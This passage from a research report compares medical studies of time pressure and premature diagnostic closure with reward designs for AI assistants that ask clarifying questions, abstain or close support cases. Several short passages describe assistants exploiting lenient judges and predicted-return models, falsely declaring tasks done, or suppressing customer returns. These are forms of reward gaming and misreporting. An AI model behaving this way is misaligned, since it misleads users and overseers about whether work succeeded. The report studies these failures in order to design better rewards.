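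Time pressure also did harm in the experiment with 75 residents, but only half as much (9 points instead of 18), even though the residents cut their time by more. The 9-point figure is the safer estimate because the sample was larger. The difference between the two results also suggests that the harm does not simply grow with the number of seconds saved.

After diagnosing all the cases, these 75 residents wrote down any other diagnoses that had crossed their minds. The hurried group listed 0.37 plausible alternatives per case and the unhurried group 0.51. This is fairly direct evidence of premature closure in the clinical sense, although hurried residents may have considered alternatives and then forgotten them. Even the unhurried residents recalled only about one alternative for every two cases, so they also often had a single diagnosis in mind.

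A medical student interviewed for *Fourth-year medical students' experiences of diagnostic consultations in a simulated primary care setting* was short of time and suspected panic attacks. The student said they "just ploughed on with my one differential", meaning the only diagnosis they were considering.

The hurried residents also felt more stress (5.8 compared with 4.7 on a nine-point scale). ALQahtani concludes that time pressure lowers accuracy by increasing stress and reducing the number of hypotheses. The data only partly support this. Residents who felt more stress did not list fewer alternatives, and the analysis left out accuracy because residents reported their stress and alternatives only after diagnosing the cases.

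### Experiments that found no harm

Other researchers have made doctors work faster without lowering their accuracy. ALQahtani discusses a 2014 experiment by Norman and colleagues, in which residents diagnosed 20 cases. Those told to be quick spent about 30 percent less time than those told to be careful, but both groups got 44 to 45 percent right. Monteiro and colleagues found a similar result in 2015 with residents and experienced emergency doctors.

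One possible reason is that the instructions in the 2014 experiment also stressed accuracy, so the pressure was milder. ALQahtani also proposes that time pressure does harm only when the case is neither obvious nor too hard and the doctor has moderate experience. This fits the rule for when another question is worth asking. The chance of being right is already close to 1 in an obvious case, and more time does not raise it when the case is beyond the doctor's knowledge. In the experiment with 37 residents, complex cases took almost twice as long as straightforward ones, but accuracy was only about 0.25 on the complex cases, compared with 0.8 on the straightforward ones.

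The direct evidence for this window is weaker. ALQahtani and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment with 42 residents using only the four hardest cases. They report that the difference in accuracy disappeared, but the p-value was 0.08 on half the data, so the difference may just have become harder to detect. The more experienced half of the residents showed hardly any sign of harm, but that comparison included only about 20 people.

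Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors*, gave 36 trainees in maxillofacial surgery, which treats the face and jaws, ten written cases to diagnose within a real time limit of either 15 or 30 minutes. The two groups made similar numbers of errors. But the trainees with 15 minutes averaged 52 seconds per case, or less than nine minutes in total, and those with 30 minutes averaged 68 seconds, or just over eleven minutes in total. Most trainees would probably have finished within 15 minutes anyway, so the shorter limit put little pressure on them.

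The experiment was also small, with 18 trainees per group. Judging by the spread of their scores, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 1.8 errors in ten cases. The effect was that large in the experiment with 42 residents but half as large in the one with 75, so Khan and colleagues could easily have missed a harm that matters to patients.

Being interrupted is different from being hurried. In *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022) interrupted residents with puzzles or realistic requests from colleagues and found no loss of accuracy in three experiments. The third experiment added time pressure, and interruptions still made no measurable difference.

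### Quick diagnoses are often the right ones

A doctor may diagnose quickly because of a deadline or because the answer is clear. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy among internal medicine residents* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) measured how long 117 residents took to reach a diagnosis when they weren't hurried. Correct diagnoses took an average of 115 seconds and incorrect ones 129.

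Earlier studies had found that fast diagnoses were at least as accurate as slow ones, but the fast doctors might have been better diagnosticians. Staal and colleagues ruled out that explanation by comparing each resident's correct diagnoses with the same resident's incorrect ones. Case difficulty is still a likely explanation, since easy cases are both quicker to diagnose and easier to get right. The result therefore gives no reason to think that rushing doctors would improve their diagnoses or do no harm.

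Staal and colleagues also tried to mislead the residents by first showing them similar cases with other diagnoses. These earlier cases had no significant effect, so the researchers could not test whether residents make errors unusually quickly when a first idea misleads them.

The residents were more confident when their diagnoses were correct, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. But they wanted to consult another resource in 59 percent of the cases they got right and 68 percent of those they got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors who stop when they feel no need to look further would therefore stop on many wrong diagnoses too.

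### When doctors have to look for the information

In most of these experiments, doctors saw the whole case on the screen, including the test results. The experiments therefore test whether hurried doctors think less carefully about facts they already have, whereas an assistant that settles on an answer too early often hasn't obtained the facts.

*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* comes closer to this problem. Participants first answered clinical questions without help or time pressure, and got 31 to 36 percent right, about as many as by guessing. They then answered again with a system for searching the medical literature:

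| Time pressure during the search | Correct before | Correct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 31% | 41% | 10 points |
| Medium | 35% | 55% | 20 points |
| Low | 36% | 65% | 29 points |

High time pressure removed almost two thirds of the benefit of searching, a much larger loss than in the experiment with 75 residents. This is probably because the participants here knew little about the answers at the start, so their answers depended almost entirely on what they found.

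Time pressure in ordinary work may have less effect. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* reconstructed residents' decisions in 55 cases. In the 11 cases where they felt short of time, they used about as many pieces of information as in the others (8.1 against 7.9) and considered about as many options (3.2 against 3.3). This is weak evidence because there were so few cases and the pressure wasn't randomly assigned. A complicated patient can make a doctor feel rushed and also provide more information to consider, which could hide an effect of the pressure.

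Some doctors stop collecting information early on purpose. A review, *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, describes interviews with 21 general practitioners about their work outside normal hours. They dealt with the immediate problem, stopped there and made sure there was reliable "safety netting", such as telling a patient when to seek help again. This can be sensible for the same reason as guessing first when a wrong guess is easy to correct. But the doctors also reported getting little feedback, so they may often not have known whether the safety netting had worked.

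### What an early idea does to the inquiry

The order and wording of a case can suggest a diagnosis before the doctor has considered alternatives. Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, tested this on 39 emergency physicians with a case that pointed to pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. One version began with the typical signs in textbook terms, such as "hemoptysis". The other scattered the same signs through the text in plainer words, such as "blood-tinged sputum". Some doctors had only 62 seconds to read the case before the screen moved on.

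The wording affected whether doctors included pulmonary embolism among their three most likely diagnoses (p = 0.01). The time limit had no significant effect (p = 0.09), but the study was too small to rule one out. Among the 32 doctors who named pulmonary embolism, those with the time limit were more likely to put it first, which may mean that pressure concentrates attention on the leading diagnosis. However, this estimate is extremely imprecise, and ranking embolism first was not a mistake, because the case was written to suggest it.

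Meyer and colleagues gave 156 medical students a suggested diagnosis instead. Each student assessed a simulated patient who was having a heart attack. The patient was a mannequin with a pulse, and a doctor in another room provided its voice. When asked why he had come, the patient said his family doctor had sent him because of an emergency, a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism, depending on the group.

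| Family doctor's diagnosis | Students with the correct final diagnosis | Questions asked (median) | Questions per minute (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 7 | 1.8 |
| Heart attack (correct) | 94% | 5 | 1.3 |
| Pulmonary embolism (wrong) | 27% | 7 | 1.4 |

Students who received a diagnosis asked fewer questions per minute, but only those who received the correct diagnosis asked fewer in total. Students who received the wrong diagnosis had five minutes instead of four, to give them time to check it. Asking two fewer questions did no harm when the diagnosis was correct, so those students saved time sensibly.

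The students with the wrong diagnosis asked as many questions as those with none and still usually missed the heart attack. Within this group, asking what the pain felt like and whether it spread predicted a correct final diagnosis, while the total number of questions did not. Students who had shown in a questionnaire that they knew these were typical signs of a heart attack were no more likely than other students to ask about them.

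Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Among 44 physicians, 95 percent of those given no suggestion made the correct diagnosis, compared with 65 percent of those given the wrong one. Both groups asked about the same number of questions. All but two of the physicians given the wrong suggestion either made the correct diagnosis or ordered an electrocardiogram, a heart recording that would probably have prevented harm. Only 54 percent of the students given the wrong suggestion did either.

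The trial compared different first ideas, not different amounts of pressure, so it shows that premature closure can happen without any added reason to hurry. Counting questions is also a poor test for premature closure, because the misled students asked about as many questions as those who had received no diagnosis.

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used reading time to look for premature closure. They gave 58 students 12 written cases in which a striking but misleading detail appeared at the beginning, at the end or not at all. One case described a man with liver cirrhosis who had had prostate cancer surgery five years earlier, which might lead a student to suspect that the cancer had returned.

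| Misleading detail | Accuracy (0–1) | Errors that matched the detail (0–1) | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 s |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 s |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 s |

When the misleading detail came first, students' reading time fell by 11 percent. They spent 16 percent less time per word on the physical examination results, which came on a separate screen after the patient's history. They seem to have settled on an explanation and then paid less attention to the rest, since weighing competing diagnoses for longer should have increased their reading time.

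Al Essa and colleagues believe this is the first direct measurement of premature closure, but they acknowledge that the students may instead have read on mainly to confirm their first idea. A misleading detail at the end led to nearly as many errors matching that detail as an early one did, without a significant drop in reading time, so reading less cannot explain all the mistakes. The instructions told every student to work as quickly as possible and said that "the first impression is often correct". Without an unhurried group, the experiment can't show whether hurrying makes the effect of an early clue worse.

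### Speed in real emergency departments

In a hospital, delay can harm patients, and doctors can respond to pressure in ways that a written case does not allow. Chan (2018), in *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, found that emergency physicians accepted fewer new patients near the end of their shifts. They spent less time on the patients they did receive then, but treating those patients cost more, so spending less time evidently did not mean doing less to the patient.

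Pressure from colleagues can lower costs instead. *Haste or Waste?* (Silver, 2020) compared how the same emergency doctors worked alongside different colleagues. When a group made a doctor work faster, that doctor ordered fewer tests and spent less money, and more patients died. Yet doctors who generally spent more time and money did not get better results than other doctors. A hospital that compared its fast doctors with its slow ones might therefore wrongly conclude that making a doctor hurry does no harm.

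England's four-hour target had a much more favourable result. From 2004, public hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered this to 95 percent. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that managers could lose their jobs over poor results. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, while hospitals received an average of $140 for treating an emergency patient.

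Gruber and colleagues had no ordinary comparison group, because the target covered the whole country and no one had systematically recorded waiting times before it. They used the pattern of departures instead. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* (2018), which summarises their analysis of 15 million visits, a visit was 2.5 times as likely to end in the last ten minutes before the limit as in any other ten-minute period. From the rest of the pattern, they estimated when the patients who left in those ten minutes would have left without a target, and what would have happened to them.

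They found that the target shortened the stay of affected patients by 21 minutes, or 8 percent. Doctors ordered more tests, and patients became 12 percent more likely to be admitted to a ward. Many of the extra patients seem to have been admitted mainly to meet the target, since they received little further treatment. But deaths within 30 days fell by 14 percent among the affected patients, and deaths within a year by 3 percent.

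This conclusion holds only if the patients whose departure moved to before the four-hour mark were otherwise like the rest. Gruber and colleagues compared the patients' recorded characteristics and found little meaningful difference, though doctors may have noticed things that weren't recorded.

Shorter waits are a more likely reason for the fall in deaths than increased admissions. Deaths fell most in the patient groups whose waits fell most, but did not fall more where admissions had risen more. The researchers caution on VoxEU that this part of the analysis does not prove causation. Still, most of the avoided deaths involved conditions that fast treatment is known to help.

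The four-hour target and the experiments with residents measured different kinds of time. The four hours began when the patient arrived, so they included the queue, which could be shortened without reducing the time for diagnosis. A doctor who was running out of time could also send the patient to a ward, where other doctors would continue the investigation, whereas the residents in Riyadh had to commit to one answer. The target therefore rewarded moving patients on, which did not always require a final diagnosis.

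In terms of the stopping rule, delay probably harmed patients more than hospitals had been allowing for, and the target brought their decisions closer to reflecting that harm. National death records allowed the researchers to conclude that patients benefited. The hospitals' own measure, the share of patients who left within four hours, would have improved just as much if doctors had sent sick people home.

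### What carries over to a trained turn cost

The harm from hurrying residents or penalizing an assistant for each turn should appear on problems where further inquiry would change the answer. So ALQahtani's window of difficulty probably has a counterpart in assistants. A turn penalty tested only on very easy and nearly impossible problems could look harmless, even if it removed useful questions from all the problems in between.

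The effect of early ideas also applies to assistants, at least roughly. A customer who begins with "I think my router needs an update" suggests a diagnosis, much as the family doctor did, and an assistant might then skip the question about the weather. This could happen without a reward for speed, as the medical language models that Handler and colleagues tested also committed too early without one. A penalty for each turn would give the assistant another reason to accept the customer's idea.

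The size of the effect does not carry over to conversational assistants. The residents lost 9 or 18 points of accuracy under a particular kind of pressure, perhaps partly because of stress, which is not known to have an equivalent in a language model. An assistant that is penalized for each turn can also leave questions unasked, so the search experiment may be a better guide to the risk than the written cases.

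The effects of time pressure and training also differ in how long they last. The false deadline affected eight diagnoses, and the residents could then return to their usual way of working. But an assistant trained with a penalty for each turn keeps the policy it learned after the penalty ends, and applies it even to users who have the whole evening to find a fault. Doctors might also form lasting habits under a speed target, but none of these studies followed doctors from years of hurried work into a job where they had enough time.

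## How can quick help be rewarded without rewarding premature closure?

A reward that encourages quick help without premature closure has to distinguish useful turns from wasted ones. A fixed penalty per turn can't do this, because it penalizes the router assistant as much for a useful question about the weather as for asking for the same account number twice. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 try to account for this difference.

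### Paying for what a question brings out

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, took 4,930 real requests to a commercial assistant and removed part of what each user had asked for. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points became a request to work on the article. A simulated user knows the missing details and reveals one only when the assistant asks about it. Any other question gets a reply such as "you decide for me".

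Before training, a separate language model writes several possible questions for each stage of a conversation, and the simulated user answers them. This produces a map of where each question leads. A question that uncovers something new earns

α × min(new facts, cap) + average of (coverage − λ × turns) over the paths that follow.

Coverage measures how well the final answer fits what the user wanted, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is a penalty for each turn. The reward for a question that uncovers nothing is the average value of the second part of the formula across the available questions, minus λ.

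Suppose α is 0.1 and λ is 0.05. A useful question that leads to a coverage of 0.8 after one more turn earns 0.85. A useful question that leads straight to an answer with a coverage of 0.65 earns 0.75, while an empty question earns 0.65. The design therefore still penalizes later turns, useful or not, but new facts and a better answer can outweigh the penalty.

Before training, Qwen3.5-27B asked a question in response to 2 percent of the vaguest requests. After training, it did so for 91 percent of them but only 5 percent of complete requests, and coverage rose from 0.38 to 0.67. A prompt that encouraged questions was far less selective, producing them for 47 percent of the vaguest requests and 43 percent of the complete ones. When Zhang and colleagues removed the forward-looking part of the reward, coverage on the vaguest requests fell by 0.07. Removing the reward for new facts lowered it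 by only 0.01, so most of the benefit came from rewarding the quality of the eventual answer.

When facts are counted, a fact earns its reward even if it would not change the answer, but only if somebody has listed it in advance. The router assistant would be rewarded for learning about the weather only if the weather were on its list. This test can't expose that weakness. The map also ends a path once a language model judges that the known facts are sufficient, so if that judgment is too lenient, the training data could include examples of stopping too early. The simulated user is also unusually cooperative, so Zhang and colleagues regard their gains as an upper bound.

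Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, reward the narrowing of possibilities instead. Their assistant has to outline an object in a picture or video when the user's description fits several, such as "the red car" in a scene with two. With a reward for the final outline alone, the model often stopped while the request was still ambiguous, or repeated itself. They therefore added half of

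(H₀ − H_K) / H₀ + share of questions that ruled something out,

where H₀ is the entropy at the start, here the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, and H_K is the same quantity after the last question. With eight candidates, three questions that each halve the number bring both parts to 1, for a total of 2. Stopping after one such question leaves four candidates and earns a third plus 1. The second part alone would score these two conversations equally, so the entropy part is what discourages early stopping.

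These two terms raised the score for accurate outlines from 46.4 to 48.9 and cut the average number of questions from 3.8 to 2.8. With further feedback on individual words, the score rose to 52.0 and the average fell to 2.5. The assistant became faster and more accurate without a penalty for useful turns. This evidence is encouraging, but the task is very different from customer support.

Unlike cars in a picture, router faults are hard to list and can't reasonably be treated as equally likely. Dividing by H₀ makes this worse, because ruling out one of two causes earns the full score of 1 whether that cause explains a third of such faults or one in two hundred. In the second case, the question barely helps the customer.

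### Comparing an answer now with an answer later

A designer can avoid counting facts by estimating how much better the final answer would be. Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, trained an agent to correct health misinformation in conversation. It should ask another question only if

expected quality at the end − quality now > c × n,

where n is the number of questions so far. This is close to the earlier rule, p′ − p > c, but it looks to the end of the conversation, so it can approve two questions that help only in combination. The charge also rises as the questions accumulate. The table shows how the Llama version of the agent behaved with different rewards:

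| Reward for asking | Average turns | Quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Final quality, c = 0.01 | 3.56 | 0.72 |
| Final quality, c = 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| Final quality, no charge | 5.83 | 0.51 |
| Gain after the next reply only | 2.00 | 0.60 |

The agent in the last row stopped too soon because its reward did not include anything a question made possible later. Allowing questions without a penalty did even more damage, which is odd because the agent should be able to answer at least as well after asking.

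The way Song and colleagues built the training data may explain this result. The formula uses the average result of asking, but their examples score a question by the best continuation they found. If one continuation reaches a quality of 0.9 and another 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the best is 0.9. An agent that could already answer at 0.75 should then answer, but the example trains it to ask. A small penalty per question partly offsets this overestimate, so the result doesn't show that users' time is worth exactly 0.01 per question.

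The new method's advantage over simpler methods also varied by dataset. On the main dataset, a Llama agent that asked questions only when it was uncertain reached a quality score of 0.69 in 1.3 turns, a short exchange that many users might prefer. On a second dataset it scored only 0.60, compared with 0.72 for the new method. These scores are a language model's ratings of how well the correction suits a simulated person, and they don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

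### Paying an assistant to hold back

A model has no incentive to ask for missing information if the reward treats every reply without an answer as a failure. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* changes the reward for problems split across several messages. In most training conversations, the model eventually receives every piece of the problem and gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. In the rest, some pieces are never provided, and the model gets a reward of 1 only if its last reply contains "Abstain".

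Training begins with complete problems and works up to problems split into five pieces. The model moves to the next level when its average reward reaches 80 percent of what it earned on complete problems. With a threshold of 100 percent, working through the levels took over 1,000 training steps instead of 90. A threshold of 60 percent left the model worse at solving split problems than before training.

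The share of conversations with withheld pieces mattered even more. In the Qwen3-1.7B table, "performance kept" is accuracy on split problems as a percentage of accuracy when all the pieces arrive together.

| Share of practice conversations with pieces withheld | Performance kept | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
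| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

A tenth was enough to teach the model to abstain and also gave the best performance. Abstaining is easier to learn than solving problems because it takes one word. At a half, the model abstained so readily that it stopped solving problems it could have solved.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, make abstention cost something when it is unnecessary, and pay more for an explanation of what is missing. Leaving aside a point for correct formatting, their rewards are:

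| Reply | Question has an answer | Question can't be answered as it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the model would solve half of the answerable questions it is unsure about and could explain the gap in 80 percent of the unanswerable ones. Abstaining on an unanswerable question then has an average reward of 0.86. Without the −1, abstaining has the higher expected reward once the model thinks a question is more than 37 percent likely to be unanswerable. The −1 raises that threshold to 64 percent.

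The 3-billion-parameter model's results roughly matched this arithmetic. Without the penalty, it refused 36 percent of answerable questions and got 46 percent of them right. With the penalty, it refused 20 percent and got 57 percent right, but it also declined fewer of the unanswerable questions, 68 percent instead of 82. Caution still lowered its accuracy on answerable questions, since a version trained without any unanswerable questions got 67.5 percent of the answerable ones right, though that version almost never declined the unanswerable ones.

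Both methods score a refusal as a final result. The user never supplies the missing fact, so neither method teaches the model whether its question would have been worth an extra turn. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) partly addresses this by rewarding a request for the missing fact most, an answer that states its condition less, and a plain refusal less still. A conditional answer can still provide quick help. For example, the router assistant could recommend the update and add that, if the drops began with the cold weather, a technician should check the cable outside. This takes no extra turn and gives the customer the right next step if the update fails.

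### Paying for speed only after success

A designer can also multiply the reward for success by a factor for speed instead of subtracting a penalty for each turn. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then multiplies by a factor that falls with the number of turns but never below 0.3. *TAMTRL* (2026), which trains models to compress long documents, similarly multiplies the reward for each turn by the correctness of the final answer. A quick failure then earns no more than a slow one, so the model gains nothing by giving up early.

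A quick guess can still earn more reward than a careful question, just as it can under a steep discount. A false closure also earns the full speed bonus if the judge accepts it. In customer support, the multiplier should therefore depend on evidence from outside the conversation. For example, an internet provider could check whether the line stayed up the next evening.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) leaves a reasonable amount of work free. It trains agents to use software tools and subtracts

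α × max(0, calls − B) / B,

where B is a budget of one and a half times the number of calls the task requires. A task that needs four calls has a budget of six, so the first six cost nothing. Removing this penalty lowered combined performance on three benchmarks by about 9 points. The budget also suits GRPO, because equally successful attempts within it earn the same reward and leave no small difference to magnify.

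A company can't easily tell how much work a problem requires. The same complaint about a dropped connection may take two turns or six to resolve, depending on the cause. The company could set a turn budget for each type of complaint, using past cases that stayed solved, and make it large enough for the harder causes. It would then have to accept some unnecessary turns in easy cases.

The reward an assistant gets for announcing success also matters. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on a model that generates an image, inspects it, and either repairs it or declares "DONE". One training run gave a penalty of 0.5 for declaring a faulty image done and no bonus for declaring a correct one done. Another run added a bonus for a correct "DONE" and a penalty for editing an image that was already correct.

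With these additions, stopping was worthwhile whenever the image was at least as likely to be right as wrong. Final accuracy dropped from 82 to 79, and 112 of the 116 remaining failures were images the model had wrongly declared done. The test introduced the bonus and the editing penalty at the same time, so it can't separate their effects, and each version was run only once. Still, it is the most direct demonstration in this report that rewarding correct closure can produce premature closure. A support assistant might likewise do better with a penalty for false claims of success than with a bonus for closing cases.

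### Taking reward back when the customer returns

The router fault escapes all these designs if the judge sees only the conversation. Recontact can reveal it later. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1, each turn costs c, and the company deducts k if the customer returns with the same problem within 48 hours. Let d be the share of customers with a false closure who do return. If the judge accepts a wrong answer with probability q, the gain from asking first becomes

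(p′ − p)(1 − q(1 − kd)) − c.

Setting k to 1/d removes q from the formula and restores the honest rule, p′ − p > c. If 40 percent of customers with a false closure return, the deduction for each return should be 2.5. A hundred false closures then lead to 40 returns and a total deduction of 100, the same as if all 100 customers had returned with a deduction of 1 each.

With p = 0.8, p′ = 0.95, c = 0.1 and a judge that accepts everything, asking lowers the expected reward by 0.10 when returns carry no deduction. Deducting 1 for each return reduces the loss to 0.04, and deducting 2.5 turns it into a gain of 0.05. Taking back only the original reward of 1 can therefore be too little to make asking worthwhile.

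This correction depends on d, which the company can't work out just from knowing that some customers never return. It would have to contact a random sample of those customers, or check their lines, to find out how many still had the fault. It should do this separately for different groups, because customers who struggle to explain the problem may be less likely to try again. A single value of k would then penalize failing those customers too little.

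The assistant can also change d, the return rate after false closures. If it tells people to wait two weeks before writing again, and d drops from 40 to 20 percent, a deduction of 2.5 recovers only half of the undeserved reward. When people return for unrelated reasons, the assistant loses reward it deserved, so the company has to check whether the new complaint is about the same problem as the old one. A longer window for counting returns catches more failures but also includes more unrelated returns.

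Delay is a more practical obstacle. Training normally scores a conversation as soon as it ends, but this reward arrives two days later, when a newer version of the assistant may be in use. The company could train a model on old conversations to predict whether a customer will contact support again. The model would only need to learn that hurried fixes lead to more repeat contacts than fixes that follow the right question, without identifying which customer has a loose cable. But an assistant trained on these predictions can learn to exploit their errors, so the company would have to keep comparing them with actual repeat contacts.

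A penalty that arrives late also has to be assigned to the turn that caused it. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives rewards for individual turns from a single final result. The method improved training on maths tutoring, document writing and medical recommendations. It could in principle trace a customer's return to the turn where the assistant skipped a question, but it can't supply outcomes for customers who never come back. None of the training experiments described here has used recontact as a reward, so its benefit remains a prediction.

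### Measuring what the assistant missed

Even in simulation, the end of a conversation is weak evidence that the problem was solved. In the complaint scenarios by Ng and colleagues, the simulated customer sends the same closing signal when the agent has met its expectations and when the conversation is going nowhere. A tester therefore needs a hidden record of the true problem to compare with the assistant's answer when the conversation ends, and should not count corrections made later, after a user complains.

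The same record can list the facts that a sound answer requires. An assistant that closes the conversation without knowing one of these facts has taken a risk, even if it guessed correctly. Checking for missing facts distinguishes careful answers from lucky guesses, which measuring accuracy alone cannot do. The list should include only facts that would change the answer, or assistants will be rewarded for asking needless questions.

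A false closure rate needs a clear denominator. If an assistant records 800 of 1,000 conversations as solved and 80 of those problems persist, 10 percent of its closures are false, but only 8 percent of its conversations end in a false closure. Customers can use the first figure to judge how far to trust the word "solved", while the second also falls when the assistant closes fewer cases. Reports should give both figures alongside the number of problems the assistant actually solved. For agents that can take actions, *DRIP-R* (2026), a test for shop assistants that handle returns, compares what the agent promised with what it did, which would catch a refund that was promised but never issued.

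A tester can count unnecessary questions by giving the assistant each plausible reply to a question and checking whether its final answer changes. If no reply changes the answer, the question was unnecessary. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) uses a simpler pair of rates: how often an agent asks when the task is unfinished, and how often it stops when the task is finished. Agents that learned from only one kind of example did well on one rate and badly on the other. The paper's trained questioner scored in between, and the selection rule required agents to stop at least 85 percent of the time when they had finished. Averaging the two rates would hide this tradeoff.

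None of these measures shows directly whether the assistant should have continued. A continuation test does. The tester reopens closed conversations just before the closing message, makes the assistant spend up to three more turns on the problem, and compares the new answer with the old one. Closure was premature if

average success after continuing − success at closing > c × extra turns,

with c set to what a turn really costs the user. Each conversation needs several continuations, because one lucky reply proves little. The tester also has to reopen conversations that ended correctly, and use the same neutral wording for all of them. Otherwise the assistant could learn from the reopening itself that its answer was wrong. Including the correct ones also reveals how often further questions talk it out of a good answer.

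*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) runs a similar test. It gives models logic problems with missing facts and rejects any answer until they have asked a minimum number of questions. Models stopped too early more often when more facts were missing. When they had to ask at least three questions, they asked more than three, so the rule did more than delay the same answer.

Recorded support chats allow only part of a continuation test. Stoianov and colleagues saved each customer's records as they stood at the time of the chat, so an agent can repeat an old case and look up the same information. That would show whether another search would have helped, but not how the customer would have answered a new question, which requires a simulated or real person.

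### Both errors on one scale

An assistant that never asks and one that never stops can be equally unhelpful, and separate measures don't say which is worse. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, combine the errors in a test called RegretBench. Each request has several possible meanings, and a simulated user has one of them in mind. A conversation scores

1 if the assistant finds the right meaning, otherwise 0, − λ × assistant's tokens − penalties.

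The penalties cover questions that don't help to distinguish the meanings, questions after the matter is settled, and similar faults. Regret is the reference strategy's average score minus the assistant's. Normalised regret then divides this by the most that asking could gain:

(reference − assistant) / (reference − best immediate answer).

A normalised regret of 0 means the assistant matches the reference strategy, 1 means it does no better than the best immediate answer, and anything above 1 is worse than answering immediately. Suppose the reference strategy scores 0.9 and the best immediate answer scores 0.4. An assistant that gives that answer has a regret of 1. An assistant that finds the right meaning 95 percent of the time but loses 0.55 points along the way also scores 0.4, so its regret is also 1.

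| Model | Questioning turns | Success | Score | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 | 0.002 | 39% | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.2 | 79% | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.4 | 84% | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.1 | 80% | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 4.1 | 74% | −4.24 | 8.75 |

K2-V2 almost never asked questions and usually chose the wrong meaning. Llama 4 Scout was correct about twice as often, but it wrote so much text and asked so many poor questions that its regret was nearly the same as K2-V2's. Accuracy alone would have put Llama 4 Scout level with GPT-4.1.

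K2-Think V2's questions explain only part of its result, though it looks like an extreme case of asking too much. It lost about 4.6 points to the token charge, or over 1 point per turn, compared with 0.1 for Llama 4 Scout. The likely cause is long written reasoning, which uses computing power but which the user may never read. To compare premature closure with over-asking, a tester should charge for the user's turns and reading time separately from the model's computation.

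Ta and colleagues also made the simulated users less helpful. When users gave contradictory replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked over twice as many questions as it did with cooperative users, yet its success rate fell from 71 to 67 percent. Llama 4 Maverick kept its success rate near 77 percent but also needed more turns. However, the scale penalizes every wrong answer equally, so a needless restart and a deleted file would count the same. The reference strategy is also the best only within the benchmark's own list of questions and meanings.

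### An experiment that would isolate the turn cost

The experiment needs several copies of one model, trained on the same tasks with the same simulated users, training formula and number of steps. Only the per-turn penalty and the judge should differ. The formula should leave out GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, so that a small penalty stays small. The assistant must also be able to end the conversation itself, because many earlier experiments used a rule to end it or set a minimum number of turns.

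About a third of the tasks should contain a hidden second problem, like the loose cable joint, so that the fault returns that evening unless the assistant asks the right question. The rest should have one cause, so that asking every time is not the best policy. The tasks should also range from easy to nearly impossible, since a penalty for each turn can do the most damage on tasks of medium difficulty.

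The strict judge inspects the simulated connection after the next evening and gives credit only if every fault is gone. Gao and colleagues describe a similarly strict result in which a shop agent scored 0 because it overlooked one of several items the customer wanted to return. The lenient judge reads only the transcript. Before training, the researchers should measure how often it accepts wrong answers, and how often the model succeeds with and without the key question. The formula then gives a prediction for each run. With p = 0.8, p′ = 0.95 and a lenient judge that accepts half of all wrong answers, the gain from asking would be:

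| Turn cost | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.15 | +0.075 |
| 0.05 | +0.10 | +0.025 |
| 0.1 | +0.05 | −0.025 |
| 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.125 |

The runs with a turn penalty of 0.1 are the most informative. If the assistant keeps asking questions under the strict judge but stops under the lenient one, the combination of a turn penalty and a bad judge causes the damage. If it stops asking even with a penalty of 0, something else in the training is the cause. If it stops under both judges at 0.05, the training method exaggerates the penalty.

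Each combination needs about five training runs with different random starts, or 40 in total, because two runs with the same reward can produce models that behave differently. The researchers should test every finished model with the measures above, including the continuation test. They should leave the turn penalty out of the model's instructions, since *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* notes that telling a model its turn budget can change when it stops.

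The simulated users should be checked separately. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that their picture assistant scored 45.3 after training with a small simulator and 52.0 on the same test after training with a large one. Repeating the tests with a second simulator, and with users who are vague or leave early, would show whether the effect depends on one simulator. A judge that looks sound at first may also fail later, as the counselling assistant's did. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* addresses this by adding penalties during training for new ways of exploiting the judge, but that would change the reward halfway through this experiment, so it is better to keep both judges fixed and record the exploits.

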